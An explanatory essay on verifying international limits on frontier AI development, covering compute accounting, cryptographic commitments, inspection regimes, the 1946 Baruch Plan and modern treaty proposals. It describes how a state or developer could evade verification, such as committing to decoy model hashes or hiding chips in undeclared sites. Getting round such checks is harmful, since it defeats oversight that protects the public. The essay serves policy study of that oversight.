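# Verifiable and trustless computing, and Baruch-style international control, as ways to limit dangerous AI

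## The problem of checking a rival's AI development

AI verification means checking whether a state or company follows the rules it has accepted for building and running artificial intelligence. Most interest in it comes from proposals to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A limit might cap the size of new systems or require safety tests before release. Some proposals would give an international authority the power to license dangerous work and inspect for violations, much as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Others rely on computing methods that would let rival states check each other, or even hold each other to a limit, without much trust between them. Both approaches depend on the difficult task of finding out what a rival is doing with its computers.

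Demand for such tools grew in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the signers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps and warns about "the challenges of verifying compliance". IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

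*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses the standard game theory term for this situation. Suppose two states each score 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In any single year, racing scores higher whatever the other state does, so both race and both get 1. Over many years, restraint can hold if each state abandons it once it catches the other cheating. Let δ be the weight a state puts on next year's score relative to this year's. A state that cheats for n years before the other notices scores 5 a year for those n years and 1 a year afterwards, so restraint does at least as well only if δⁿ ≥ 1/2. If detection takes one year, δ must be at least 0.5. If it takes four years, δ must be at least about 0.84, and if the cheating is never detected, cheating always scores higher.

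The numbers are only an illustration, but Harack, Trager and colleagues make the same general point in *Verification for International AI Governance*: quick detection helps sustain an agreement much as patience does, and neither helps unless punishment follows. The model probably makes AI agreements look too easy to sustain, because it assumes that there is always a next year. If a few months of secret work could give one side a lead that the other never makes up, later punishment would be worth little, and a state would want to catch the violation while it is still under way.

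Arms control has roughly followed this logic. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would threaten them much. Harack and colleagues think governments may see enough strategic value in AI to insist on robust verification in any major agreement.

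Every nuclear arms control agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on each side's own means of observation, such as satellites and spies, and for much of the Cold War these were enough. Satellites can also spot a large data centre (a building full of servers), and its size and power supply allow a rough estimate of the number of chips inside, but satellites cannot show what the chips are doing. The same hardware can be used to build a new AI system, answer customers' questions or run a scientific simulation. An intelligence service may learn more, but it cannot count on doing so year after year, and a government that reveals its findings may expose how it got them. Checking a rival's AI development therefore requires the rival's cooperation.

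### Why computation is the usual thing to control

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training adjusts the weights, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. The first stage, pretraining, produces the raw model, and later stages shape its behaviour and skills. Inference is running the trained model. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and AI chips are processors that do this very fast and in parallel.

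Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a cluster of chips. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data, and inference takes two FLOP per weight for each token the model handles. A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on sixteen trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, the field's standard chip for comparisons, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nine and a half months on ten thousand H100s, or about one month on a hundred thousand.

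Those quantities are why most proposals start from computation, or "compute". *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, notes that the compute behind frontier training had doubled about every six months for a decade, and that it comes in physical objects that a state can detect, count and withhold. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and nobody can tell how many copies exist. Electricity can be measured too, but it has too many other uses, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Few firms can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that cutting-edge production requires. Harack and colleagues contrast this with cyber weapons, which someone might build in any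 country on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware.

The weak point in this case is the premise that dangerous AI will keep needing large amounts of compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough. A reply pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, frontier models become easier to develop in secret as the compute they need falls, because the work can be hidden in more places.

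The companies have meanwhile begun to discuss other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Each company also measures the loss on its own model, so a rival would still need to know which model was measured and whether the company had a better one elsewhere. Answering those questions again requires checking the chips.

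### Fixing data in advance

Many of the methods for answering such doubts rely on three tools from cryptography. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page document or a terabyte of model weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash or to recover an unknown model from its hash.

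A commitment is a short value that fixes data now, so that its owner can reveal the data later but not change it. For example, a developer could publish the hash of a finished model, which reveals nothing about the weights. If inspectors want to test the model a year later, the developer brings the weights to a secure room, and the inspectors compute the hash themselves. If it matches the published one, the weights are identical to last year's, and the developer has not swapped in a tamer model. A bare hash is too weak for data that others could guess. If a state commits to the number of chips at a site, a rival can hash every plausible number and see which one matches. The state therefore attaches a long random string to the number before hashing it, and reveals the string only when it reveals the number.

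A digital signature shows who made the commitment. The developer signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. As long as the private key stays secret, an outsider cannot forge the signature and the developer cannot later disown it.

A developer can commit to a false statement. The one in the example may have published the hash of a decoy while doing its real work elsewhere. Commitments are most useful when they come before the inspection. If a developer has to commit to a full log of the year's computing before it learns which entries the inspectors will open, it can still lie in the log, but it cannot tailor the lie to the entries they choose.

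### Verifiable, trustless and enforcing

The terms "verifiable", "trustless" and "enforcing" should be kept distinct, though they are often used as near synonyms. A claim is verifiable if another party can check it. A check is trustless if it works without trusting the other side or its equipment. A system is enforcing if it blocks a violation rather than revealing one.

Trustlessness is a matter of degree. Anyone can recompute a hash on their own machine, so that check is about as trustless as any. If a state's AI chips keep a signed log of what they run, a rival can check the signatures, but it has to trust that the chip's maker left no secret way to forge them and that nobody has opened the chip and extracted the key. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore thinks that rivals would need joint audits of hardware and software to rule out back doors. *Mechanisms to Verify International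 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) frames the problem as Washington and Beijing checking each other, and stresses that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without exotic cryptography, but their governments have to trust them and the host has to let them in.

Nuclear practice separates enforcement from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Hardware could combine the two, since a tamper-proof chip that blocks forbidden work also provides evidence that the work did not happen. But enforcement does not have to be trustless. A manufacturer that can switch off a chip from abroad can enforce a limit effectively, but the country that bought the chip has to trust the manufacturer completely.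 Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Four questions

Baker and colleagues break verification into parts that apply to almost any rule on large-scale AI, which they define as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. A prover, the party whose computing is in question, reports its large computing sites and what it runs on them. Each computation it reports is called a declared workload. A verifier, which may be another government or an international body, checks the reports and has to find out four things.

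1. **Are the declarations accurate?** A prover might report a harmless computation and run a different one.
2. **Are the declared workloads permitted?** A prover might report honestly that it has deployed a model without the required approval, or trained one on prohibited biological data, and hope that nobody notices.
3. **Does a known site run undeclared work?** The reports may be true as far as they go, and leave out what the chips did at night.
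4. **Do undeclared chips exist?** They could sit in a secret building, in an unreported corner of a known one, or in small lots across a country.

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, then all large-scale computing complies with the rules. A prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will choose the widest, so the regime is about as good as its weakest check. If a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but a 10 per cent chance of finding hidden chips, its chance of catching a cheat is in effect 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might combine a small violation at a known site with another at a hidden site, neither large enough to count on its own. Setting the threshold for each check at half the size that matters would deal with that case.

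Checking a narrower claim requires answering fewer questions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that the model on a given set of chips is one that has passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the field's prospects, but the example is sound. Checking this claim does not require a search for secret data centres, whereas checking that no one in the country is training a larger model does.

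### Proving a negative, and keeping secrets

The difference between those two claims applies generally. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it can only accumulate evidence that it lacks the capability or that no team anywhere on its territory is working on it. Its rival can always suspect that the work is happening in a building it has not seen.

According to Harack and colleagues, verifiers tie the process to declarations, which contain concrete and testable claims, and look separately for omissions. They can also make use of the finite supply of a key input, because every chip with a confirmed use is one fewer that could be doing something else. This helps only to a degree. If a country had computing capacity equal to a million H100s and inspectors could account for 98 per cent of it, the remaining capacity, equal to 20,000 H100s, could complete a training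 run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months. Inspectors would also need an accurate count of all the chips, and secret production would make their count too low.

A state could in principle prove its compliance by opening everything to inspection, but the information that shows compliance may also make the state less secure. Political scientists call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus against him. AI secrets are especially easy to transfer. A rival that copies the weights has the model, and one that learns the training methods can build its own. The locations of AI chips are also sensitive if armed forces come to depend on them, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear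 bases were.

The tension arises even when no foreign government is involved. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic invited METR, an independent evaluator, to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed. Anthropic chose its evaluator and cooperated with it, whereas two rival states would each have more to hide and would be less willing to trust anyone's account.

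The tradeoff is sharper the more a check reveals beyond whether a rival is complying. A check that revealed nothing else would avoid the tradeoff, which is the appeal of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without disclosing anything beyond its truth. A cruder version is a computer that both sides have inspected and guard together, which takes in models and data and outputs only "pass" or "fail". Experts disagree about whether engineers can build such systems well enough to withstand a determined state. For verification through hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

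## The 1946 plan for atomic energy and why it failed

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful, rid the world of atomic weapons and protect states that complied from states that cheated. Only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviet Union had started a crash programme to build one the previous August. A board of consultants to the State Department wrote the first version of the American plan in March, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the Commission in June. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

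### A ban that inspectors could not check

Historians call the first version the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of it.

Most people at the time had in mind a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to check each country's atomic industry. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from the same idea but concluded unanimously that it could not provide security. Peaceful and military atomic work are mostly the same. An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that enrichment plants separate from the common form. A reactor that generates electricity can also supply plutonium for bombs.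 An inspector at a national reactor would therefore have to find out what its owners meant to do with the plutonium, and notice if they changed their minds.

Inspection would take a great many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. Besides checking accounts and gauges, the inspectors would have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also need to know the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of policing, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads.

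They worried more about rivalry. As long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, it would suspect its neighbours of preparing to make bombs, and that suspicion alone would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Having foreign officials question its citizens for signs of bad faith would do little to ease the tension.

### Making the activity itself the violation

The consultants proposed moving dangerous atomic work from national control to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, build and operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium from it, or building the weapon.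 Countries and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually operating some power stations. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science advanced, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to do its own research.

Under this arrangement inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Spotting a prohibited operation is much easier than telling whether someone is misusing a lawful one. The consultants called the opening of a national mine, enrichment plant or plutonium reactor a "red light".

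A secret programme would also have to hide every stage from the mine to the bomb. Suppose there were five stages, each with a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice. If those chances were independent, the whole programme would have only about a 17 per cent chance of escaping notice. A government that is good at hiding a mine is probably also good at hiding a reactor, so the true figure would be higher, but the government would still have to avoid detection at every stage. This argument depended on there being a material that every bomb programme needed. Uranium was that material, because no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction. Geologists also thought that rich deposits formed only under very special conditions.

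The plan still required some inspection. Geologists would need access to look for ore, and the Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors to advise and observe. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to let inspectors in. The consultants did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

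The 1946 plan also provided for its own collapse. The Authority could not defend its plants against a host country's army, so it would spread plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance". As a last safeguard, a country that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could seize similar ones and start making bombs at about the same time.

Two of the plan's technical assumptions held up poorly. The first was that "denaturing", or mixing bomb material with other isotopes so that it would still run a reactor but would not explode, would make some power stations safe enough for national ownership. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the additive with a large effort, and guessed that it would take two or three years to turn the material from one power reactor into a few weapons. By 9 April, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal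 Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had convened a group of its leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about AI and similar technologies, judge that the consultants had relied too heavily on a speculative fix.

The other assumption was that uranium was scarce. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that controlling every mine was no longer workable. Even if every country had signed in 1946, within about ten years the Authority might have needed a new way to catch cheats.

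### What Baruch kept and what he changed

President Truman made Baruch the American delegate to the Commission largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and wrote his own plan, but kept most of their design. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities and the power to inspect and license the rest. The Authority would have the sole right to study atomic explosives, and it would distribute its plants and stockpiles around the world. Nations and their citizens could still do ordinary research, use tracers and produce some power under licence. Baruch was vaguer than the consultants about mines. The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, but the form of control would depend on the deposit.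 Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as handing mining and refining to private industry, and suggest that protecting business may have been one of his aims.

Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment. The consultants had wanted violations to show up early enough for other nations to respond, and had left those nations to decide how, alone or together. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or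 sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

The plan put American disarmament at the end. Once a control system was working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy. Until then, it would release information and hand over facilities in stages. The Authority's charter would define the stages, and Baruch gave no dates.

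In this he followed the first version. Acheson's committee had written in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any specific time, and that Washington would decide when to stop. Barnard and colleagues also put control of raw materials first. They recognised that the order of the steps might be "decisive for the acceptability" of the controls, but considered it a matter for negotiators, separate from whether the system would work. The order became one of the negotiators' main disagreements.

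### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have had states renounce atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone had a working system for finding Soviet ones. According to a press report, *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past), the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by recounting earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

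Gromyko then softened one point at the end of July, when he told a committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions for violations, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. But with the veto, the Council could never impose them on the Soviet Union. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

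By October one of his advisers, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, thought this position was weak and wrote to Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces what happened next through cables from Stalin's files. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would belong to the Security Council's system, so the concession did not affect the veto.

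The Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Peter Kihss covered the session for the *New York Herald Tribune*, in a story that appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.) The vote could not put the plan into effect, because the Commission could only send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947. OSTI's *International Control*, by US Department of Energy historians, describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947", although token debate continued into 1948. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took over inspection and regulation but never owned the world's dangerous plants.

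### The veto and the order of steps

The veto was the most public dispute, but probably not the most important one. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act without the Security Council, even by going to war. War was the only sanction likely to matter against the Soviet Union, and no voting rule could make going to war easy. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They add that Baruch had campaigned so hard for abolishing the veto that the American public's expectations left him little room to compromise.

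That may be slightly too dismissive. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Skobeltsyn expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Without a veto, a hostile majority could have declared the Soviet Union a violator and given an American attack some legal cover. Even so, abolishing the veto would not have produced a force willing to punish a great power. (Some modern designs try to avoid the vote altogether by building enforcement into the hardware.)

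The order of steps was a harder problem. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its atomic research, and that their value lay in how little the Americans knew about them. A survey of raw materials would make Moscow reveal its deposits early, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Washington could then abandon the plan and keep the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda* focused on the same point. The order Gromyko proposed had the opposite fault, because it asked the Americans to give up their advantage on trust.

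Smaller steps would have reduced what each side risked at any one time, but they would not have solved the problem, because a country cannot take back a map of its uranium mines once a rival has seen it. In the late 1940s such a map might also have served as a list of targets. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could get the bomb. Truman never ordered an attack, but in 1946 Moscow could not be sure that he wouldn't. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked dangerous to Moscow, under the consultants' version as much as under Baruch's.

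### Whether either side wanted an agreement

The explanation best supported by the archives is that Stalin was set on building his own bomb. He committed to the programme in August 1945, months before either American plan existed. The cables show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely and edited Soviet proposals line by line, but nothing in them suggests that he considered stopping the programme. Holloway thinks they criticised Baruch's plan and offered a presentable alternative to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on to build a bomb whatever the talks produced, and thought Stalin knew that Truman would keep the American bombs.

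This evidence is limited because Gromyko was speaking long after the event and the cables deal with tactics more than motives. The wording of the November concession on inspection does not by itself show whether it was a propaganda move or a cautious opening. Propaganda seems more likely, given the bomb programme and Stalin's dislike of foreign missions on Soviet soil.

It is also doubtful that the United States was sincere. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to have a plan drawn up, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of the year his administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise. Oppenheimer later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

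Optimism about the American lead made that attitude easier. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and someone who believed him could let the talks fail and expect to stay ahead for about that long. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima.

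Historians disagree about how much Baruch mattered. In Summerscales's account, the Soviets were cautiously interested in the consultants' report but rejected Baruch's version at once, which suggests that his changes did real damage. Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as deliberate propaganda, while others see a sincere but hawkish offer. Zaidi and Dafoe think that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Archival evidence supports their view. Both the consultants' plan and Baruch's would have ended Stalin's bomb programme and sent foreigners to survey Soviet territory, and he was unwilling to accept either condition. Nobody formally offered him the consultants' milder version, however, so the claim that he would have refused it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin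 had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

### Wide support that did not last

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising how far the idea got. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and officially proposed to give it up to an international body. Ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the plan. Atomic scientists campaigned for international control, and so did people concerned mainly with national power, some because the policy was popular and some because they expected to be able to blame Moscow when it failed. The Second World War and a frightening new technology had made radical proposals respectable.

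The support was shallow, however. In an October 1945 poll, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the UN Security Council. A month earlier, about 70 per cent had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned much of the public and some officials against cooperation. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegation to withdraw from the talks.

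Zaidi and Dafoe draw practical advice from this. Supporters of control should build a coalition of people with different motives and expect some of them to leave. Officials near retirement may be more willing to take up an idealistic policy, as Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, did just before he left office. Technical experts should help write the plans, because Oppenheimer was the only main drafter who understood the physics. But they also need political allies, since the scientists had no way to respond when Truman handed their work to Baruch.

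Secrecy did harm within the United States as well as between the two countries. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Groves could win arguments about the Soviet timetable because those who disagreed with him were not allowed to see or discuss the same information. His control of the information made it harder for the government to get a good estimate of how long its lead would last, which it needed to decide whether to trade that lead away.

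All this comes from a single case, as the study acknowledges, and the Soviet record is much thinner than the American one. AI also differs from atomic energy in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has shown everyone the danger. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful to a military. The consultants could treat a national uranium mine as a warning in itself because uranium had few other uses. Ordinary businesses all over the world already use AI chips, so the AI plans named after Baruch cannot treat every data centre in national hands as a violation.

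## International authorities proposed for AI

Most authorities proposed for AI would control chips, much as the authority in the 1946 Baruch Plan would have controlled uranium. Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways and much harder in others.

### AI chips and enriched uranium

Most power reactors run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell civilian from military uranium by measuring a sample. But after a computing job ends, nothing about the chip shows whether it was used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to watch the work while it happens or check records of it afterwards.

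In 1946 the United States government held nearly all the world's bomb material, but AI chips belong mostly to companies, and some are already unaccounted for. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A register that covered only newly made chips would miss them. However, a hidden stock would soon become outdated, because AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, whereas uranium-235 keeps indefinitely. New chips are also hard to get in secret. Uranium is found in many countries, but most AI chips are made with a single TSMC process that perhaps two or three factories can run.

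Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied again and run on any suitable chips. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than Scher and colleagues would permit for a new one, and had published the weights of many of them. No agreement can recall those copies, so their proposed agreement would only limit further training of those models. The ease of copying is also why they want to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes, because afterwards inspectors would have to control every use of the model as well.

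Uranium work tends to leave traces, such as radiation and particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. A finished computation leaves no trace outside the computer, so inspectors have to detect a data centre by its size. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and Scher and colleagues consider a site that large hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably also find 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Better algorithms make detection harder by reducing the number of chips a project needs. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen at a comparable rate. On the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in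 four years.

Scher and colleagues adapt the 1946 consultants' rule about national uranium mines by treating large undeclared data centres and unauthorised work as violations in themselves. Under their text, states would presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is aiming to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

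Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their fifteen-article agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They want every country to join. An Executive Council would hold power under the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit others with enough leverage over AI.

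The Council would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would set the detailed rules, which either government could veto. The Body's Director-General could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other members could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and sometimes join the Council's debates, but would have no vote.

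The coalition would own hardly anything. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. A company with a large data centre could keep it and continue running existing models there under supervision, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Large training runs would be illegal. Medium-sized ones would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The Technical Body would also monitor chip factories, and the Council could cap yearly production so that no member could stockpile chips before leaving the coalition.

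Limits on chips would not be effective for long if algorithms kept improving, so the agreement also restricts some research, including better ways to train general-purpose AI and designs for more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work, and auditors would work inside the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. But the 1946 consultants thought this sort of policing would breed resentment, and AI researchers would probably resent it just as much.

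In an earlier MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a central agency authorised AI development and, under *Article IX*, supplied the auditors. In the later version, the United States and China supply them. Each country also runs its own verification through its intelligence services and receives everything the Technical Body learns, unfiltered. The change reflects an assumption that neither government would trust an international agency's word about the other. It would also give both governments a detailed view of every other member's data centres, which some of them may not like.

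The two vetoes make training easier to stop but secret sites harder to inspect. A medium-sized training run needs approval from both governments, so either can prevent it. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected secret site, also needs approval from both, so either could block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A government that blocked an inspection would look guilty, and its rival would still have spies and satellites. Even so, the agreement might add little to what those spies and satellites could find at secret sites in the two countries that matter most.

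A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to spend that year giving up or destroying its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still act against it if it went on to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to make barriers to leaving effective, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured the sanctions.

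In one proposed sequence, the United States and China would enter an agreement gradually. They would begin with joint declarations, then confidentially exchange information about data centres and give advance notice of large training runs, and they would test their verification methods before the full agreement took effect. Both would disclose similar information at about the same time, whereas under the 1946 Baruch Plan the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium while the United States kept its bombs.

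Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse their new powers to centralise computing and track researchers. But they argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because ten people or fewer could end up controlling a superintelligence.

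### A cap and a pause button

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. The signatories would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate over an international agency to enforce the cap. Gromyko wanted roughly the same order in 1946, with the ban signed first and its enforcement negotiated later. The drawback in both cases is that countries would agree to the ban before there was an international agency to enforce it. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) starts with national measures to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, and then adds an international commission to set limits, a tribunal and a joint research laboratory.

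Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe tools that such a commission could use. Their "pause button" combines limits built into the chips, a system for tracing chips from factory to user, and legal controls such as licences and production quotas. They compare it to income tax, where a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for evasion. Similarly, rules would set a limit on computation, chip licences would block violations in advance, and audits would look for the ones that got through. An expert panel would revise the limit as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the diplomatic groundwork to others, so they do not settle which governments could order a pause.

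### Plan A, a deal without a regulator

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, does not want a complete halt. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends what the group calls Plan A, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Other countries with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain eventually join. There is no global regulator. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing.

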